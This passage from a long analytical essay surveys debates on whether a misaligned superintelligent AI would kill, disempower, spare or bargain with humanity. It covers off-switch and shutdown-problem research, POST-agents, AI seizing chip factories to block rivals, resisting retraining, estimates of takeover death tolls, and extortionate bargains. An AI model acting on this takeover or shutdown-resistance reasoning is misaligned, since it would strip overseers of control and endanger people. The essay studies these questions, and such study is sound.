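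The design assumes that the game lasts for one decision and that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide without her. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, in which too much certainty makes a robot unwilling to defer to an irrational person and too little makes it inefficient. If an AI kept getting better at predicting what people want while they remained as fallible as ever, overruling them would eventually appear to serve their interests.

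### The threat of a rival

People might still threaten an AI that they can no longer switch off. Soares's second argument for why an indifferent AI would kill everyone is that a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build another. People alone might be too weak to challenge the AI, but a new superintelligence might be strong enough, and it would probably want the same resources for some other purpose. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

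The worry is reasonable. The AI could lose far more to a rival than it would gain from a forest or a power station, so this argument doesn't depend on how much people's resources are worth. But Soares compares killing everyone with defending against a finished rival, and the AI could instead stop people from building one. Building a rival with present methods takes advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity. Few factories make the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

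Suppose the AI's plans are worth 100 if no rival appears and nothing if one does. Left alone, people have a 40% chance of building a rival. If the AI controlled the chip factories and the large data centres, the chance would fall to 2%. Control therefore raises the expected value of the AI's plans from 60 to 98. Killing everyone could add at most 2, and only if it had hardly any drawbacks for the AI beyond those of control. It would also deprive the AI of any human labour it still needed.

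A defender of Soares could answer that control has to last. People might hide chips, or find a way to build a powerful AI with far fewer of them, and a small risk in each decade would add up over thousands of years, just as the yearly risk of an override did. Killing everyone would end the risk for good. But the risk should fall over time even if humans survive, because the first AI would keep growing. A rival built in secret a century later would start with a few hidden machines, while the first AI would have the resources of a planet or more. The risk from a rival is greatest soon after the first superintelligence appears, when its lead is small. That is also when it is least able to wipe out humanity and survive the loss of human industry.

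Fear of a rival is therefore a much better reason for an AI to disempower people than to kill them. If the AI took over the chip industry and watched people closely enough to keep them from rebuilding it, they would have no say over one of their most important technologies. The AI might not need to do even that if people banned building more superintelligences and it expected them to enforce the ban.

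### Whether reason requires an AI to protect its goal

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, which the case for resisting retraining assumes. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end itself. The convergence thesis relies only on the choice of means, and they argue that an agent can give up a goal without failing to choose suitable means.

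In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She doesn't press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and paints. On the second day she no longer wants one and stops painting. She never fails to do what the goal requires while she has it.

An obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted the wall blue and chose not to press the button. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later, except when the missing means is the goal itself, because she fails only after the goal has stopped being hers. A critic responding to Southan's LessWrong post about the paper objects that not taking a necessary step is irrational whether or not the agent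 later counts the result as a failure. This seems right. If Marian threw her only paintbrush into a river on the first day, that would be a mistake at the time, even if she lost all interest in walls that night.

Writing out how an agent scores the future makes the disagreement clearer. Let V₀ be the agent's present goal and Vₜ the goal it will have at time t. One kind of agent maximizes the expected sum of V₀ over all future times. It has a reason to resist retraining, because a retrained version of itself would do badly by V₀. Another kind maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ, scoring each moment by the goal it has at that moment. A participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that this second agent would want to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve, rather than calmly accept whatever goal it was given.

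Southan accepts in the same discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AIs will have self-protecting preferences. He says the paper argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal, and doesn't predict what an AI will do. The objection therefore does little to reassure anyone who expects training to produce AIs that judge plans by their present goals. It is also weaker against some forms of interference than others. If people locked the proof-searching AI out of its computers, it would still have the goal of finding proofs and would fail to achieve it.

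### Agents with no preference about how long they run

A more practical objection is that developers might build an AI that pursues its goal competently but has no preference about when people shut it down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains why this is hard. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. He proves that if the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to prevent people from pressing it. He also argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and shows that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later.

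The proofs assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it is indifferent to tampering with the button as such. Thorstad objects to the last assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes might prefer to keep running until they tell it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He adds that a shutdown request is itself evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Both points depend on the agent caring about people's wishes or about the harm, since an AI indifferent to both would learn from the request mainly that someone was about to press the button.

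Thornley's theorems also assume complete preferences, meaning roughly that whenever an agent has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either will create one. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is exactly indifferent between shutting down after one year and running for ten. If it could make one more paperclip in the ten-year case, it would prefer to run for ten years and would have a reason to protect itself, so developers could not rely on its indifference.

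His proposed solution is to give up completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. A POST-agent that wants paperclips prefers more paperclips to fewer when it compares two lives of the same length. It chooses at random between lives of different lengths, no matter how many more paperclips one of them contains.

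For example, such an agent might run for one year and make 10 paperclips, or for ten years and make 100. If it leaves the button alone, each is equally likely. By diverting one paperclip's worth of effort to blocking the button, it could raise the chance of the ten-year run to 90%. An ordinary maximizer compares averages of 55 and 90 paperclips and blocks the button. The POST-agent compares 10 with 9 for the short run, and 100 with 99 for the long one. Blocking means fewer paperclips in both cases, so it leaves the button alone.

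Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions on its choices will behave as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. Clark accepts that such an agent falls outside his argument, which assumes complete preferences. But developers would have to train the agent to be like this, and the training would have to last. Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while keeping it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could lose out through a series of bad trades, and might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

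So far the evidence that such training works comes from simple settings. Thorstad discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where stepping on a button makes the game longer. The agents learned to choose each game length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that this wastes coins. In his example, an ordinary agent always steps on the button and has five moves, while a POST-agent often has only two, however many coins the longer game would bring. That is a real drawback if people want the AI to keep going, though they could often extend its run themselves. The proposal is meant to prevent agents that always lengthen their own run when there is more to collect.

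Thornley's POST proposal covers shutdown but not the requirement that an AI accept modification. If retraining doesn't count as the end of a life, a POST-agent that wants paperclips would still rather spend ten years making them than be retrained to spend those ten years making furniture. It would also still have a use for other people's steel, since more steel means more paperclips in a life of any length.

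## The reply that humans are cheap to spare

An AI that had already disempowered humans and did not care about them would probably kill them as its industry spread over the Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, largely accepts this. But he argues that such a powerful AI would give up so little by keeping people alive that it would need only a very slight reason to do so, and he thinks many AIs would have one.

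Christiano made the argument in 2023, in a comment under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as sparing animals or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano argued that with so little to gain, an AI with even a tiny wish to keep people alive would spare them.

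Soares answered that his post was only about why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would kill people, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He agreed that the case for expecting everyone to die also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people even slightly. He believed they won't, but didn't want to debate it there.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed almost entirely with Christiano. He thought even an indifferent AI might spare people because they could be valuable for science or trade, and because it might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. He also disputed Soares's claim that killing people would be easier than stopping them from building a rival. He wrote that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much more energy than the people themselves use.

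### What an AI would give up

An AI that spared people would mostly lose time. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He thinks this delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

Cosmology supports the second figure. Because space is expanding, a probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost in a year is about

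3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay loses one part in 66 billion. The delay would matter much more to an impatient AI.

The length of the delay depends on how the AI spares people. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. He expects this to take less than a month. Leaving the Earth undamaged would mean building more in space at first, which he thinks would take less than three years longer, and probably less than one. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. An AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter.

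These estimates assume a single AI, or several that cooperate. Suppose instead that two equally large AIs each double their industry every month and will divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up half as large as the other. Its share of the universe falls from a half to a third, although the two AIs together lose almost nothing. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and a slight concern for people would do little to prevent that.

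### The sunlight and the billionaire

In his 2024 essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that an AI would give up for the Earth to a tiny part of a billionaire's fortune. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

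or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because it is a tiny part of his wealth, and Yudkowsky expects an AI to be no more willing to give up sunlight.

Several commenters pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, so it would have been right to expect such a rich man to spare something for the less fortunate. Another objected that people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

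Yudkowsky replied that he meant something narrower. Arnault would spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it enough, so his decision depends on what he wants and very little on his wealth. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

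This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to protect people, but it doesn't answer Christiano. Being rich doesn't make someone want to help a stranger, but it can let him act on a weak wish he already has. Someone with $100 who would quite like to help a stranger probably won't give away $77, while a billionaire who feels the same might. The comparison works only if the billionaire has $77 that he wouldn't rather use for something else.

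### A small share or a small preference

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI would always have something it would rather do than spare humans. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless you want variety or get tired of peaches. Similarly, the delay needed to save the Earth might lose the AI a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for something it values only slightly, even if it has billions of other galaxies.

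A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested numbers for an AI that cares a little about people. It gains 1,000 points for every star it uses and loses one point for every person it kills, so its goal is to maximize

U = 1,000 × (stars used) − (people killed).

Killing all eight billion people would lose the AI eight billion points, as much as it gains from eight million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people, but it would wait less than 12 minutes. This assumes that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, with 100 billion stars each, so every minute of delay puts about 700,000 stars out of reach.

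Greenblatt has a different kind of concern in mind. Suppose that the AI maximizes

U = (1 − k) × (share of reachable galaxies used) + k × S,

where S is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. The number k is the weight the AI gives to their survival. This concern is separate from its other goals and satiable, since nothing beyond survival adds to S. The AI spares them if k is greater than roughly the share of galaxies it would lose by doing so.

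| How the AI values human survival | Worth to the AI | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| One point per person, 1,000 points per star | 8 million stars | 12 minutes |
| Separate concern, k = one trillionth | 2 billion stars | 2 days |
| Separate concern, k = one billionth | 20 galaxies | 5½ years |

A weight of one billionth, though small, makes human survival worth 250,000 times as much as the reader's numbers do. The formulas also give different results if the AI discovers that it can reach twice as many galaxies. The reader's AI would still trade humanity for eight million stars, while the AI with a weight of one billionth would want 40 galaxies instead of 20.

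Greenblatt confirmed in the discussion that by slight caring he means the AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people, however much it had. He distinguishes this from a slight preference, which he agrees could lose out to the value of a galaxy. Another commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to care in proportion to its resources, arguing that thinking that way about everything would make it much less capable.

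Greenblatt answered that people often care about more than how much matter ends up serving their goals. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to make an exception for people. So an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so takes few resources. An AI that cares about people to some degree could still kill them for a billionth of the universe if it valued that more.

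### Whether an AI would care even that much

In another exchange with Soares that year, Christiano based his argument on humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing in return. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Companies train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which might give them at least a little real concern for people.

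Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents in our history, such as our ancestors' need to exchange favours and their habit of understanding others by imagining being in their position. He thinks AIs are very unlikely to repeat these accidents. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because another kind of mind could lack some of them and still be kind for other reasons.

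Soares doubted that people would welcome the way an AI acted on a trace of concern for them. It could grant people's wishes so freely that they ruined themselves, or prefer an improved imitation of humanity to the original. He thought that humans who met a young alien civilization would want to teach it their own values. Christiano answered that people who try to help someone, and see that the help is unwelcome, usually try something else. He added that an AI wouldn't need deep philosophy to notice that somebody doesn't want to die. Soares then said he had become somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and change them to its liking.

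Human behaviour only partly supports Christiano. People protect some animals but kill tens of billions of others for food every year. He accounts for this by saying that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but not for arbitrarily small gains. This fits his claim that slight concern matters when the gain from killing is tiny, but it means that slight concern offers little protection when the gain is larger.

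Yudkowsky and Soares still disagree. Their supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* lists as a central point that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes human survival as a niche scenario and says that everyone dying is overwhelmingly more likely.

### Rewards and punishments from elsewhere

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might spare them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. It could expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or who would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. Some researchers think distant civilizations could also influence it without making contact, through what they call acausal trade, in which each party predicts what the other would do and acts as if they had made a bargain. For example, a civilization that had kept control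 of its own AIs might use some of its resources to further the goals of AIs elsewhere that had spared their makers.

Christiano describes a version that uses simulations. A successful civilization could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and give resources to the AIs that treat those makers kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind, as long as being kind meant giving up little.

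Soares objects that anyone rich enough to make these payments would have many other things to buy. The AI could also kill everyone, keep scans of their brains and sell the scans later if a buyer appeared. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death. But scans take up little room and would satisfy most buyers, so an AI that is unsure whether any buyers exist has a good reason to prefer them. The prospect of payment is therefore a better reason to keep scans than to keep people alive.

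Greenblatt nevertheless relies more on outside rewards than on kindness. In the discussion under his notes, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would be reason enough to spend that much, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

### How Greenblatt reaches 50% and 25%

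Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The figures are guesses, but he shows how he built them from three causes of death.

Industrial expansion contributes most. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because of outside influences. He then gives a 20% chance that this reason isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is competing with other AIs, or never acts on such a minor priority. Together, these give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a reason and that it is enough to protect people.

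He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger reason to spare people, one that would justify using more than a thousandth of its resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he reduces the 20% to 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. This last figure matches the chance he gives that the AI has no reason to spare people, and he expects everyone to die in that case.

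An AI's slight concern for humans is less likely to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. If killing most people would raise the AI's chance of winning from 98% to 99%, the gain is worth a hundredth of everything it could reach, which is ten million times a billionth. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. Greenblatt guesses that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the fight for power would kill a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

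Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be much lower, partly because human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule and an AI wouldn't. He answered that mass killing might also provoke stronger resistance, and that an AI able to gain power gradually might have little to gain from killing so many people.

The last cause is that an AI might actively want to do something to people. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. It might also harm people to pressure someone else who cares about them. Greenblatt counts changing people drastically without their consent as death. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

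Adding the chances of extinction gives about 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If people avoid extinction, he expects about 35% of them to die from all causes combined. The average death toll is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%.

The estimate that matters most is the 85% chance that an AI would have some reason to spare humanity. The reader who proposed the scoring of stars and people puts it at only 10% to 15%. Using 12% instead lowers the chance that a reason exists and is strong enough from 72% to about 10%. Greenblatt's later guesses also make 85% look slightly high. Even if the AI's own concern and outside rewards were independent and the conditions on trade were certain to hold, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%. He agrees that they are linked, since both depend on how common kindness is, which lowers the combined chance. In the same discussion he raised his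 estimate that expansion would kill most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%.

### What spared people would still lose

Christiano and Greenblatt don't think human survival would make a takeover a good outcome. Christiano wrote that a chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10% or 90%, and that he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilization. Greenblatt says that survivors would still be disempowered, and that the long-run future would probably be much worse.

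Sparing people requires little of the AI, because people in a shelter or a nature reserve can be safe, healthy and well fed without having any say in what happens to them. The AI would risk much more by giving them back control, because they could use it to interfere. Suppose an AI gave a weight of one billionth to letting people govern themselves, and a rival superintelligence would leave that AI with nothing. It would refuse to return the chip factories if doing so raised the chance of a rival by more than about one in a billion.

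## The reply that compromise and trade beat conflict

Christiano's argument depends on the AI having at least a trace of concern for people or expecting a reward for sparing them. According to another argument, even an indifferent AI that expects no such reward would usually get more of what it wants by making deals with people than by fighting them, because a fight destroys some of what both parties want.

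Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that those with goals of their own can pursue them openly. Barnett points out that people have conflicting goals too, and that most of them still live together peacefully. Wars and crimes are exceptions, which he says social scientists mostly attribute to particular incentives and failed negotiations rather than to differing values alone. His example is an AI about as capable as a human that wants only paperclips. If it stole them, it would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would stop it from getting more, but if it could own property, it could buy them instead.

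The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values*. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Hanson thinks this is like choosing a country by how sickly its inhabitants are. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place with good things to buy, a demand for their skills and little crime, and wouldn't worry much about the inhabitants' values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently. He argues that robots would only have to be similar enough to people to use the same methods.

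### Why a deal can beat a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states ever fight, given that both sides lose something by it. He thinks it isn't enough to answer that each side expected to gain, because they could have avoided the losses by agreeing in advance on a division that reflected their chances of winning. To explain a war, we also have to identify what prevented that agreement.

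He illustrates the point with two people who can either split $100 in any way they both accept or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each person. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as an even one.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this kind of model to AIs about as powerful as humanity. Let the disputed resources add up to 1. The AI wins a war with probability p, war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes what remains. The AI can then expect p(1 − d) from war, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Humans prefer a deal as long as it leaves them more than that, so both parties prefer a deal in which the AI's share is

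more than p(1 − d) and less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The width of this bargaining range is always d, because the parties can expect a total of only 1 − d from war, while a deal lets them divide the whole. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the AI accepts any share above 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and humans accept any AI share below 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If p falls to 0.3, the range runs from 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

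| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | AI's share in a deal | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 24% to 44% | 56% to 76% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% to 92% | 8% to 28% |

The inequality for when an AI gains by taking power treated the value of cooperation as fixed, but humans can raise it by making an offer. An AI that could gain by fighting would gain even more from a good enough offer. Suppose an AI controls 10% of the resources and has a 30% chance of winning a war. War would leave it with 24% on average and humans with 56%, with the rest lost, so the AI would rather fight than keep its 10%. If humans offered it 30%, it would accept, and they would keep 70%.

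The size of d depends on what the parties are dividing. A war that wrecked power grids and chip factories might destroy much more than a fifth of today's economy. To an AI considering all the galaxies it could reach, the same damage might be a tiny fraction of the total. Then both parties would still prefer some deals to war, but the range of those deals would be very narrow, and the humans' share would be close to their chance of winning.

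Fearon makes three assumptions: each side has some true probability of winning, neither side is fond of gambling, and the parties can divide what they are fighting over. He thinks they usually can divide it, at least in principle, since they can add payments or link one dispute to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. An AI and humans could easily divide electricity or land. Control of an off switch would be harder to divide, though one party could pay the other to give way.

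Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, list further simplifications in the basic model, including that each side acts as a single unit and that war permanently settles the dispute. Even when a good deal exists, the parties may also fail to reach it or keep it. Goldstein himself thinks misjudged strength and broken promises would be especially serious problems between humans and AIs.

### Why an AI might trade with people who are worse at everything

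A compromise only prevents waste, but trade can leave both parties with more than they had, even if one of them is better at every task. Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun illustrates this with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. The table uses his figures, with an AI in place of the more productive country. Each party wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
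| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total time without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total time with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

When they trade, the AI makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while the humans make 45 hot dogs and no buns. The AI then gives them 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with what they wanted and have worked less. The AI is faster at both jobs, but its lead is larger in buns, so making hot dogs takes time from the work it does best. Economists say the humans have a comparative advantage in hot dogs, meaning they give up fewer buns than the AI does for each hot dog they make.

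If the AI did both jobs a thousand times as fast, the same exchange would still save it one twenty-sixth of its time. But the saving would now be 3.6 seconds, so the exchange would be worthwhile only if dealing with slow human partners took it less time than that.

### Low wages and robbery

Comparative advantage means people can find something to sell, but they may not earn enough to live on. In the example, people can always go back to making their own food, so trade never leaves them worse off. This assumes they have their own ovens, flour and land. If people have to rent land that AIs can use more productively, the rent may rise far above anything people can earn.

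Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work with 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Employers would then pay a person little more than the price of that electricity and the wear on the machine. Suppose also that it takes a quarter of a hectare to feed one person. Solar panels covering half of that land would produce about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a day, worth about 100 times the worker's daily wage before subtracting the price of the panels. A farmer would have to compete with solar power for the land. A worker who owned the land could live well on the rent, but one with no property could starve even if AIs were happy to hire her.

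Ownership helps her only if the AI respects it. As *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and doesn't rule out that one party could do better by killing the other and taking their belongings. In the example, trade saves the AI one hour. Stealing the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns that people had made for themselves would save it all 26 hours. If a failed robbery only ended the trade for that round, the AI would benefit from trying whenever its chance of success was better than one in 26.

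If an AI robbed people, they could respond by making no more than they could hide, so an AI that expected to trade with them for a long time might prefer not to rob them. But the prospect of losing that trade wouldn't protect them from an AI that took the ovens, flour and land, since it would no longer need them to bake.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI that could make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person can make 100 videos a day, the AI could get at most 100 a day through trade, but could make 50,000 with the person's energy. The essay concludes that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people who already had some protection against it, but wouldn't give them that protection.

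*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, states that robbery would at first seem worthwhile if the property is worth more, after subtracting the effort of stealing it, than anything its owner might produce with it. This condition understates the temptation for a selfish AI, because in a trade the AI would have to pay for what the owner produced and so would gain less than the product's full value.

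Soares makes the most drastic version of the objection in his 2023 essay on why an indifferent AI would kill people. He writes that a sufficiently capable AI "takes you apart instead of trading with you" once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. It might even prefer a drone that doesn't ask for payment. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. Horses lost their economic use, and those that remain are alive because some people like having them around.

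The AI could build such drones from other materials, but it might power them with energy generated on former farmland. Once it could replace human workers with drones, people would have to rely on something other than the usefulness of their labor.

### Whether law would protect people with little to sell

Hanson accepts that people may eventually have few skills to offer. He compares their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in, who doesn't need an employer but does need the inhabitants to respect property. Hanson thinks that if robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned, because the world would be so rich. The writer who replied to Hanson had thought that law would fail once AIs were far more powerful than people, but had come to agree with him somewhat.

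In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why powerful owners might leave weaker ones alone. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would collapse, as Russia's did after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized crops. AIs that owned property might leave human property alone for the same reason.

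This argument would apply even if AIs had no use for human workers. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi contrasts his proposal with that of Salib and Goldstein, who expect AIs to want to hire people for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

Barnett adds that AIs would have their own reasons to support rules that protect the weak, because an AI that is powerful today may be weak compared with its successors. Similarly, people support protection for the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

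These reasons are strongest if AIs would see an attack on human property as a threat to AI property. Owners don't always see it that way. European settlers traded with Native Americans for centuries, and the United States still took most of their land. Settlers kept trusting their own land titles because they could easily tell which owners were at risk. Alaskans are better protected because they are citizens under the same constitution, and businesses elsewhere own property in Alaska. AIs could agree to take property only from humans, a distinction as clear as the one the settlers made. Taking only human property would be harder if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies.

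In an exchange with Barnett, a critic argued that human law is stable because nearly everyone cares about following accepted norms. If nobody did, it would be much harder to find honest police officers and judges. The critic imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus on its human business partners, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it could expect to end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. The authorities would have to catch such an AI more than half the time to deter it, and the authorities might themselves be AIs that stood to gain.

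Barnett replied that people mostly avoid cheating because it usually doesn't benefit them, and that societies change their rules when it does. Cheating with ChatGPT, for example, spread among students because it worked, and schools may respond by making students do their work in class. He also thought an AI would be unlikely to release a virus in the near future, because people would still control most of the physical world and would retaliate. Later, he argued, harming people would be easier but also less useful, because they would have little influence and would rarely stand in an AI's way. He compared them to hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever threaten anyone's plans today.

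This comparison bears on human interference but not on resource rivalry. Hunter-gatherers lost much of their land to farmers and ranchers who wanted it and had little to fear from them. Barnett considers a similar worry about wild animals, which die when people clear forests. He expects people to do better because they can negotiate and organize, and might use technology to become more capable. But negotiation works only if the AI gains something from it. If an AI could easily take the land and people had no one to enforce their claims, being able to negotiate would help them very little.

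### How small a share a peaceful bargain could leave

In the bargaining model, the division depends on what each party could get by fighting, not on who owned the resources beforehand. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, humans might keep as little as 8%, even if they started with everything. A range of divisions would leave both parties at least as well off as war, and the model doesn't determine which one they will agree on. Baliga and Sjöström show that if one party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other gets only the smallest share it finds at least as good as war, so an AI making that offer in this example would demand 92%.

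Humans might accept even less if they wanted to avoid the risk of losing everything. Suppose they value resources by the square root of their share, so each additional unit matters less to them. With an even chance of winning and a fifth of the resources destroyed, war is worth 0.5 × √0.8 to them, or about 0.45. A guaranteed 20% share is worth the same, √0.2, so they would settle for 20%, whereas people who cared only about their average share would insist on 40%. Their caution doubles the width of the bargaining range, but it also raises the largest share the AI can demand, from 60% to 80%.

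Barnett's critic called such bargains extortion and thought the terms would worsen as people had less to offer. In the extreme case, AIs might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting. That would still count as a bargain in the model if the alternative was a painful death and a war that damaged the AIs' property.

Barnett agreed that extortion could happen, but doubted that it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He expects AIs to make the economy so much larger that people could still have a comfortable retirement. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size, 8% of it would be eight times what people have now, so they could buy far more of anything that AIs can make more of. But the Earth's land and its capacity to shed heat wouldn't grow with the economy, and a small share of those might not be enough to live on.

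If people handed over 92% of their resources because an AI would otherwise attack, they would be disempowered even though nobody fought, since they would lose control of those resources against their will. In Fearon's model, an AI has a reason to prefer a deal to a war, but if the AI is strong enough, people may accept that deal only under threat.

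## The reply that what is useful is not always pursued

An AI that extorts land or electricity from people must be willing to threaten them whenever a threat would gain it more than a fair deal would. Most people pass up many crimes that would benefit them, and some philosophers think an AI might do the same. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover moves too quickly from what would help an AI to what it would do.

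### Three claims about power

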